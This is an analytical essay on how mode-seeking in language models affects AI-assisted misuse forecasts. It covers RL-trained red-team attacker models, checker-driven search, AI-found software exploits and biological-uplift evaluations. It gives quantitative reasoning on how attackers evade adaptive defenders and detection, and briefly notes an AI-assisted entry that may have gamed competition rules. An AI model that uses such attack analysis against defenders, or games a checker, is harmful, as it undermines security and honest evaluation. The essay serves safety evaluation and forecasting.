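Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that real variety probably requires training that works on whole strategies, for example by rewarding new ones or instructing the attacker to use different ones. They tested neither approach, but they describe a 2024 method by Beutel and colleagues that produced effective and diverse attacks by rewarding variety in meaning. Their negative result therefore applies to controlling entropy token by token, and other training for variety may still work. The comparison used only one run per method, so small differences between the three attackers could be due to chance.

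### When variety helps an attacker

Changing how an attacker is trained can move its success and variety in the same direction or in opposite directions. Tava's attackers became more successful as their attacks became less varied, while the entropy bonus made an attacker more varied but less successful. With adaptive replay, both accuracy and variety rose above GRPO's levels. A low variety score is therefore not evidence that a model is a weak attacker.

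A narrow attacker may work against more than one target. Bullwinkel and colleagues' single-message attacker, after similar training against GPT-4.1, succeeded on 61% to 78% of requests against three models it had never trained against. Those models shared weaknesses, and none of them was learning from the attacks.

Variety becomes valuable when the defender responds. Suppose one attacker always uses a method that works 80% of the time, and another chooses evenly among five methods that each work 60% of the time. Against a defender that never changes, the narrow attacker does better. If the defender then blocks the method it sees most often, the narrow attacker's success falls to zero, while the varied attacker's falls only to 48%. If f is the share of attempts made before the block, the two do equally well overall when

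0.8f = 0.6f + 0.48(1 − f)

This gives f ≈ 0.71, so the narrow attacker does better only if it makes more than about 71% of its attempts before the defender starts exploiting its predictability.

The example assumes that the narrow attacker can't switch methods. Tava's results suggest that it often could, since the attacks without the common opening still worked about half the time. An attacker that can see which attempts fail could retrain to make those alternatives common again. Variety is more useful when the attacker has no time to retrain or can't tell why its attempts have stopped working.

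The defender also has to learn to resist attacks it has not seen. After each update from the eighth round onwards, Tava's defender favoured the intended response on all of the last 20 training examples more strongly than the untrained defender did. Yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attempts succeeded during the final updates. Training on past attacks had not taught the defender to stop new ones, so the attacker was under little pressure to diversify.

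Training against a narrow attacker can also leave a defender less robust. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender against their 14-billion-parameter attacker and tested it on attacks from other sources. On two standard test sets, the share of successful attacks fell from 19% to 5% and from 24% to 2%. On a collection of attacks that people had used in practice, it fell only from 39% to 24%, while a defender trained with a rival method reduced it to 10%. The researchers suggest that the smaller drop may be due to the narrow training attacks, though they did not test this by training against more varied ones. If they are right, mode-seeking in a red-teaming model leaves weaknesses in the defender that real attackers could exploit.

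## Does search with a reliable checker find new things?

Tava's attackers improved because training changed their weights, but search can exploit a rare output without any training. A program prompts the model for a candidate solution, runs a checker on it, keeps it if it is better than the earlier ones, and prompts for a variation. This can work even if most of the model's outputs are typical and useless, because the program discards them.

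Consider an answer that a model gives once in a thousand attempts. Somebody who collects a thousand answers but can't tell which one works has gained nothing, since an answer picked at random still has a 0.1% chance of being right. A reliable checker picks out the right one. If each attempt costs g to generate and c to check, and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is

(g + c) / p

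If one answer in a thousand succeeds (p = 0.001), and each answer costs ten cents to generate and one cent to check, a success costs $110 on average. If an expert paid $50 an hour has to spend an hour checking each answer, a success costs $50,100. If mode-seeking makes successful answers ten times rarer, these costs rise to $1,100 and $501,000, and most people could afford only the first.

The checker must also make very few mistakes. If it accepts every good answer and a share f of the bad ones, the share of accepted answers that are good is

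p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The checker has to be more accurate when good answers are rarer. If p = 0.001 and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, only 9% of the answers it accepts are good. If it wrongly accepts 0.01%, that share rises to 91%.

Search also finds weaknesses in the checker, because the program keeps anything that scores well. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a compilation of discovery records up to August, includes a competition to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. One AI-assisted entry had a reported time of 1.828 seconds, but the organisers had not recognised it, and the compilation warns that the entry may have gamed the rules.

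### Repeated sampling and evolutionary search

In independent sampling, every attempt comes from the same distribution, so the thousandth is no more likely to succeed than the first. Evolutionary search puts the best earlier candidates into the next prompt. The model's weights stay the same, but its output distribution depends on the prompt, so each better candidate changes what the model is likely to produce next.

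Search with a reliable checker can need far fewer attempts than independent sampling. Suppose a solution needs five separate improvements, and each one appears in 10% of attempts. Independent sampling produces all five together once in 100,000 attempts on average. A search that recognises and keeps each improvement needs about ten attempts for each, or 50 in total. This works only if the checker scores partial progress and later improvements don't undo earlier ones. If the checker reports only success or failure, the search has no partial progress to build on and does no better than independent sampling.

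Evolutionary search also makes mode-seeking less of an obstacle. When a model makes the most typical edit to an odd program, the result is still odd. A long series of ordinary edits can therefore lead to a program the model would almost never have written in a single attempt.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database as the parent and puts it in a prompt with a few others as sources of ideas. Gemini models then propose edits to the parent. The system applies the edits, scores and stores the new version, and picks another parent. It can run easy tests first to reject bad versions with little computation. If the database kept only the best scorers, every version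 would soon descend from the same one, so AlphaEvolve also keeps versions that differ from the top scorers.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Google DeepMind also reported that it sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut training time by 1%.

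Similar results followed in 2026. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January that they had improved on the best known solutions to all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. The company Hiverge used its own AI system to cut the recognised record in the image-classifier competition by about 23%.

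Yet these successes have not clearly sped up optimisation as a whole. The same compilation followed seven long-running series of records, including the training time of a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration by August. Stockfish's developers had credited a language model with exactly one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster. AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, and the compilers, who used AI agents to collect the data, expect some mistakes remain. Still, most of these tasks have a numerical score that is easy to compute, which is what evolutionary search needs, so a good checker was evidently not enough to produce a surge of discoveries.

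### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has had such a surge. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions for special cases for another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three papers soon afterwards.

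*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) compares the recent pace of resolving open problems with the historical pace. It ranks the problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts. AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The table gives annual rates per problem still open.

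| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Annual rate | Resolved since May 2026 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

The success rate is no lower for famous problems than for obscure questions that few people had tried. If models could only repeat what is typical, they should have done best on the obscure ones. The famous problems include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

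Many of the techniques were familiar, though. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as possible both used it, and he still calls those solutions "deeply creative". One of the October papers took a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's full proof. Leech and colleagues note that the paper includes a new technical tool but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A proof can be new even if any specialist would recognise each of its steps, much as the models of Abdulsalam and colleagues combined familiar steps into new shortcuts.

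A proof checker confirms that a result is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the answers were already in the literature. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems went from "open" to "solved" on the main online list between January 2024 and August 2025, some because someone had found or verified a years-old solution. Existing solutions to the most discussed problems are much less likely to be overlooked, because many specialists follow those problems.

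These results are also better evidence about novelty than about variety. A mathematician needs only one proof, so a model that found the same proof every time would have succeeded just as well. The mathematical results don't show whether a model could write the thousand different messages a fraudster might need.

### How much came from search?

Most of the October results did not come from a large search. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI typically gave a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 and conclude that OpenAI can't have used the swarms of 10,000 agents it had used before.

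An agent can still search within a single attempt by trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so nobody outside the company can count the ideas the model discarded.

Formal proof checking seems to have played little part in finding the solutions. Binder estimates that the computing to solve a problem cost $110 on average, while writing the solution in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, cost $940. The estimates are very uncertain, and the first is based on only nine problems. But if the models had written out every promising idea in Lean, finding a solution should have cost at least as much as formalising it. OpenAI said that its model solved ten problems, announced in August, before formalising the results, and that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about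 $2,000 in total (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, 2026). The models must therefore have relied mostly on their own judgment of whether an argument worked.

The kinds of result that models produce are also evidence that they don't work mainly by guessing and checking. A model that did should produce many counterexamples, because a counterexample, a single case that breaks a general rule, is often easier to check than a proof. Some people suspected earlier in the year that models excelled at finding them. In Binder's top 300, however, explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results by people over the past decade. They also make up about a fifth of OpenAI's October results.

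The estimate of $110 leaves out failed attempts. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of its 4,000 problems in October, so if every attempt had cost $110, each success would have cost about $1,200, which is still very little for a research result. But the success rate depends heavily on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, while the newsletter Understanding AI reported that by August AI systems had solved only 3 of the 50 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark.

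Some of the hardest problems took far more computing. Binder estimates that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, cost $2.7 million, about 24,000 times the average. OpenAI has said that its paper on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure. These results may have depended on a large search.

Better models are the more likely explanation for the rest. As late as April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single new discovery. By then, researchers could already sample a model thousands of times, and Lean existed. Separating the two causes properly would require giving an old model and a new one equal budgets on the same problems.

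If that explanation is right, the mathematics only partly supports the second view of mode-seeking. Training would have let the newer model find unusual results in one long attempt, at least some of the time, without anyone having to sift through millions of samples from an older model.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Anyone with a copy of a program can also run it to check whether it misbehaves. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic also said that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working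 exploit by morning.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack (exploitation). The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

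Several of the benchmarks give the model a description of a known flaw, and the model must write an exploit for it. These benchmarks measure whether a model can do difficult, exact work once it knows where to look, and don't require it to discover anything. Its output must still be unusual enough to make a particular program fail in a particular way, and running the program shows immediately whether it does.

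Even here, the checker needs careful design. To succeed on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws, a model must produce an input that crashes the original program but not the repaired version. Without a rule like this, a model could pass by triggering a different flaw. Anthropic reports that leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued progress on separate security puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model completed it in ten. Ten failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, so some of the earlier models may have been close to succeeding.

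Success in a long attack depends on reliability as much as invention, so a modest improvement in routine work can look like a large gain in capability. A model that completes each step of a 20-step attack with probability 0.90 finishes the attack 12% of the time. At 0.97 per step, it finishes 54% of the time.

#### More flaws, but more searching too

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Software projects are disclosing more flaws than before, as the figures in *How much has discovery accelerated?* show. The last column counts flaws whose records credit AI in some way.

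| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to | AI credited in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

Epoch AI found a similar rise at 21 organisations, where the number of serious flaws in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their software with the new model. If earlier models could have found the same flaws with as much spending, the rise reflects more searching rather than a more capable model. The security company AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

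The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI scanners when Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools. The formula for accepted answers predicts a result like this. After earlier scanners have removed most of the flaws, p is small, and even a good detector will produce more false alarms than discoveries.

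Other organisations were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, but said it had not found any entirely new classes of flaw. Similarly, the new results in mathematics came largely from known techniques. Attackers can do harm with a new flaw of a known class, so a limit that only kept models from finding new classes would give defenders little protection.

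According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Because it is good at writing exploits, it can test suspected flaws before a person has to look at them. A Cisco executive quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) also mentions fewer false alarms, and an unnamed person in the same article says the model finds more than its predecessors when the user gives it less detailed instructions. In terms of the cost formula, the new model reduces the work of checking and spares the user some of the expert work of setting up the search.

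In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz attributes the jump to the model itself. He argues that Mythos is roughly what one should expect from a larger model and the passage of time, and that the real break was that developers could make models larger again. This is plausible for exploitation, where Epoch AI also finds a clear jump, but greater spending on search remains a serious alternative explanation for finding flaws.

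Attacks have not grown as fast as discoveries. The security company VulnCheck counted 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Attackers may be slower, since exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure. They also have plenty of older flaws to use, as Verizon's data showed.

### When checking is slow, costly or visible

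Mathematics and software are unusually easy to check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that many important tasks have no automatic test of success. Creative writing and complicated interactions can have several good outcomes, whose value depends on context or on consequences that appear much later. Developers often use another model to judge these tasks, but both training and search can exploit the judge's mistakes.

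A large search can also be impractical because real tests take too long. In Si and colleagues' follow-up study, each research idea took 100 hours or more to test. At that rate, testing the roughly 200 distinct ideas on one topic would take at least 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

With a private checker, a low p only raises an attacker's costs, but if the opponent can see the tests, it can prevent success altogether. If a failed attempt leads to detection with probability d, and detection ends the attack, the chance of succeeding first is

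p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table uses d = 1%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average attempts needed with a private checker | Chance of success before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |

If mode-seeking lowers p from 10% to 0.1%, an attacker with a private checker thus needs 990 more attempts on average, which may take minutes. An attacker without one loses most of their chance of succeeding, and more computing doesn't help because the defender will tolerate only so many attempts.

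Attackers can avoid this limit where they can test in private. They can run widely available software on their own machines and fail as often as they like before approaching a real target. A particular organisation's network, or the judgment of the person who reads a message, is harder to copy. Attackers can build an imitation, but an attack that works on it may fail if the real defences differ.

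A model that can predict the outcome of a test would also weaken the limit. Suppose a model screens its own ideas before anyone tries them, and lets through all the good ones but only 1% of the bad ones. If one idea in 1,000 is good (p = 0.001), the attacker then needs about 11 real attempts per success instead of 1,000, and the chance of succeeding before detection rises from 9% to 91%. When tests are slow, screening would also save time. At one laboratory experiment a week, it would cut the time per success from about 19 years to less than three months.

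Such accurate screening is hard to achieve. Models get better at judging proofs and programs partly because developers can train them on millions of checked examples. Where real tests are slow, expensive or visible to an opponent, there are far fewer examples, and an attacker has little way of knowing whether the model's predictions are accurate.

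## What follows for forecasts of misuse

Suppose 1,000 attackers each want an unusual output that a model gives once in 100,000 attempts. Each can make 100 attempts and has a reliable checker. The pass@k formula gives each attacker a 0.1% chance of success, so on average one of the 1,000 succeeds. The table shows how two changes affect that average.

| Change | Attackers who get the output |
|---|---|
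| None | 1 |
| A better prompt makes the output ten times as likely | 10 |
| Each attacker makes 10,000 attempts | 95 |
| Both | 632 |

On the first view, that mode-seeking is a real limit, the number stays near one until developers train a model that behaves differently. On the second view, that mode-seeking is easy to undo, attackers will soon reach the lower rows, so a forecast should assume the best available prompt and as many attempts as attackers can make. On the third view, familiar attacks matter more than any of these numbers. If a familiar method already works for half the attackers, independently of the rare output, a forecaster who ignored the rare output would miss less than a tenth of all successes in the first three rows, but nearly two fifths in the last row.

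Forecasters would therefore watch different things under each of the three views. Under the first, they would watch for new training methods. Under the second, they would watch the price of attempts and the spread of private checkers. Under the third, they would watch the number of attackers and how quickly defenders fix known weaknesses.

### Why a short test can miss a rare output

If a dangerous output appears once in a million attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts has only a 0.1% chance of producing it. Ten million attempts produce ten such outputs on average, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing none. A developer could see no dangerous output in a test and still release a model that will almost certainly give one to somebody.

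An attacker who made all ten million attempts would still have to find the ten good outputs. A program that checks one output per second would need 116 days on a single computer, or little more than a day on a hundred. A specialist who checked each output in five minutes would need more than 400 years of full-time work. If the attempts came from many different users who had no checker, about ten of them would receive something dangerous and might not recognise it.

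When a model has learned to withhold information that already exists, a user can more easily recognize a correct answer by comparing it with other sources. A test with few attempts is therefore most misleading for known information and for outputs that a program can check. Such a test can also miss rare outputs that contain new ideas, but far fewer attackers could use them, because checking the ideas takes an experiment.

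### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If a developer takes one answer per query, a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance will usually look as safe as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. Measuring the probabilities reveals the difference. A larger set of queries will also usually include some riskier ones.

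Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n it follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are positive constants. To estimate them, they give each query a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

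Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, and the formula multiplies it by the same factor, 5/6, for every further tenfold increase in queries. For 100,000 queries it is 6 × (5/6)³, or about 3.5, so the riskiest query should produce the behaviour about once in 3,000 answers. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly not have revealed the behaviour.

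To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. Underestimates are usually worse for safety than overestimates. Their method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

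Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. Those forecasts were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual values. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

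The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Real attackers change their queries when they fail, which Jones and colleagues did not study. They also did not test forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times the size of the test, although commercial models answer billions of queries. Mode-seeking could also affect the test. For each substance, all the queries came from repeating one instruction to one model, so they may have been more alike than the queries of thousands of different people. In that case, the riskiest real queries could be worse than the forecast suggests.

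Novel threats pose a larger difficulty, because the researchers had to specify the harmful answer, or at least a key term, in advance. A forecaster can't do this for an idea that nobody has had yet. They could instead check whether each answer works, but for a new biological design the only reliable check may be months of laboratory work. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting leaks of known information than to forecasting invention.

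### Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons

Some safety frameworks treat known and novel threats separately. Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

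CB-1 corresponds to the third view, because it is about spreading existing knowledge to more people. A limit on novelty should matter most for CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gives four main weaknesses as reasons: few novel ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would notice. Experts and generalists who tested the model reported that it kept arriving at the same design however they prompted it.

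This is the clearest case of a developer's risk judgement resting partly on something like mode-seeking. But Anthropic doesn't report the number of prompts, attempts or distinct designs, so the repetition could reflect anything from a strong habit to a complete lack of alternatives. The other three weaknesses are different problems, since a model that proposed a hundred different designs but couldn't tell which were feasible would still be a poor substitute for a specialist.

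People can also make up for some of a model's weaknesses. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and language model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which teams included specialists, and a team without them received the highest score for innovation. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the task was defensive, but the result suggests that tests of a model's own ideas can understate what people can do with it.

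Anthropic has judged several models in a row not to have crossed the higher threshold, CB-2. In June, it called the decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

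Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but doubts that this way of testing will detect a sudden jump in advance. He also asks what score would have led Anthropic to a different decision. In the results he quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty".

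A jump could follow even if each ability improves gradually. Suppose a successful design requires four steps, and a model gets each of the first three right 80% of the time but the fourth only 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the design 2.6% of the time. Raising the first three to 90% increases this to only 3.6%. Raising the fourth from 5% to 50% then increases it to 36%. Somebody who tracked only the overall result would see almost no progress and then a tenfold rise. If generating unusual ideas is the weak step, a method that fixes it could have this effect, but only if the other steps are already reliable, and the other weaknesses that Anthropic lists suggest they are not.

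### A trial with novices

The largest public trial of laboratory uplift is mostly evidence about known threats. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks representing steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

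The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant in the full sample. Combining the data, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

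These results don't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that, even if the models had doubled the odds of success on the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since both models and people's skill in using them are improving.

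The trial measured competence because every task had a known solution and a fixed standard of success. Participants had to find the right instructions, choose materials and develop practical skills, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. When the models failed at assembling DNA, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and more original suggestions would not have fixed those errors. The trial therefore tests the third view's assumption that models help more people use familiar methods, but supports it only weakly. It provides almost no evidence about whether a model could help a specialist invent something.

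The trial also offers a rare check on forecasts. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predictions) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The second figure was about five times too high. Their forecasts implied that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's range of uncertainty. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but they may have been right about how much models help.

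### Four kinds of misuse

How much a limit on novelty should change a forecast depends on the kind of misuse. The table compares four.

| Kind of misuse | Does it need novelty? | Is checking cheap? | Which change in models would release a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating known methods | Rarely, unless filters learn the usual wording | Often, because the attacker soon sees whether the method worked | Lower cost and fewer mistakes in long tasks |
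| Finding software flaws | It needs a new flaw, but usually of a known kind | Yes, if the attacker can run the software | Cheaper attempts and fewer false alarms |
| Facing an adaptive defender | It needs unpredictability and sometimes a new method | Only if the attacker can copy the defence | Reliable use of random choices, and training that rewards new strategies |
| Designing a new biological threat | Yes | No, because experiments are slow, costly and dangerous | Better ideas, together with accurate predictions of which will work |

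The second and fourth rows both involve something new, but a forecaster should expect faster change in the second. Recent progress has been strong on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. By contrast, Mowshowitz saw only a modest improvement in the biology exercises.

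Forecasters should also be careful about what counts as novel when they consider software flaws. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop "novel offensive capabilities", but earlier security evaluations show that a model can find a new flaw of a known kind without such capabilities.

Forecasts for known methods can start from records of past misuse, but these records lag behind the strongest models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the cases in the September threat report from Anthropic (2026) involved its Fable or Mythos models. A forecast based on those cases mostly describes what attackers did with weaker models.

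How easily a model's suggestions can be checked also depends on the attacker. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme could test the suggestions in its own laboratories, slowly but without alerting anyone. It may also already employ specialists, in which case a model's ideas would add less. A small group without laboratories or specialists has more to gain from a model that can do a specialist's work, but is less able to find out whether the model is right.

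When defenders adapt, the forecast depends mainly on how fast each side learns, because attackers can already use a random number generator to choose among known options.

### Should anyone count on an unplanned limit?

A safety engineer has good reasons not to rely on mode-seeking to prevent misuse. Nobody designed it as a safeguard, so nobody is responsible for maintaining it or reporting when it weakens. Developers also have strong reasons to remove it, since scientists and writers want models with original ideas. A new prompting method could weaken it in existing models. Once a sufficiently capable open model lacks it, no company can restore it in the copies people have downloaded.

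The counterargument is that a forecast should describe what is likely to happen, including the effects of accidents. Leaving out a limit that currently holds makes the forecast too high, and that has drawbacks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which also affected legitimate researchers. Repeated warnings that don't come true may also lead people to ignore later ones.

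The importance of the omission depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. In the earlier example, a catastrophe has an expected harm of 10 units a year, or 100 if models can supply the missing idea. Suppose developers release five new models a year, each with a 10% chance of permanently removing the limit.

| Time of forecast | Chance that the limit still holds | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
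| After the next release | 90% | 19 |
| After one year | 59% | 47 |
| After three years | 21% | 81 |

A forecaster who ignores the limit always predicts 100, which is about five times the right figure after the next release but less than 25% too high after three years. A forecaster who assumes the limit will last always predicts 10, which is about half the right figure after the next release and about an eighth of it after three years. The counterargument is therefore strongest for short forecasts, and the case against relying on the limit gets stronger for longer ones.

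The 10% figure is invented, and the record is too short to support a good estimate. Anthropic judged that four models released between June and November, from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2. Even if each release were an independent test of the limit, its persistence through all four would be compatible with a chance of removal as high as 53% per release. The releases were also closely related models from one company, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests.

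A decision about safeguards can reasonably be more cautious than the forecast, because a missed catastrophe does far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 but still restricted access to its more dangerous biological capabilities. The best way to reconcile the two arguments is to include the limit in the forecast, with an estimate of how long it will last, and to choose safeguards that would still work without it.

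### Measurements that would help

Evaluators could start by reporting success after one, ten, a hundred and a thousand attempts, along with the cost and how they recognised a success. This would show whether a model lacks an answer or gives it only rarely. If they needed specialists to identify the successes, they should also report the specialists' hours, because an attacker would need the same help.

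The claim that a model keeps producing the same design is also easy to test more precisely. Evaluators could give the model a harmless design problem, such as protecting a crop, several hundred times, using ordinary requests in some trials and requests for lists in others. Specialists who did not know the source of each answer could then count the distinct ideas and judge their feasibility. If asking for lists greatly increased the number of feasible ideas, the second view would be right about this task. If it increased only the number of infeasible ones, the model's judgment would be the remaining obstacle.

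That judgment needs a separate test. Evaluators could show a model research proposals whose results became known only after its training data ended, and ask it to predict which succeeded. The share of failures it wrongly accepts matters most, because good ideas are rare. A steady fall in that share would be an early warning for the fourth row of the comparison, possibly before any complete design became feasible.

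Trials with people need to be larger. At the completion rate Hong and colleagues saw in the internet group, a trial would need roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as theirs, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. A separate trial with trained scientists working on problems without a published solution would come closer to measuring help with invention.

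For adaptive defenders, researchers could measure how often an attacking model succeeds before it reaches a set number of failures and the defender blocks it. The usual attack success rate gives the first failure and the thousandth the same weight.

Developers could answer Mowshowitz's question by publishing, before they test a model, which results would lead them to conclude that it had crossed a threshold. They would also have to keep the threshold stable or explain how a change affects earlier results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so judgements before and after it may not be directly comparable.
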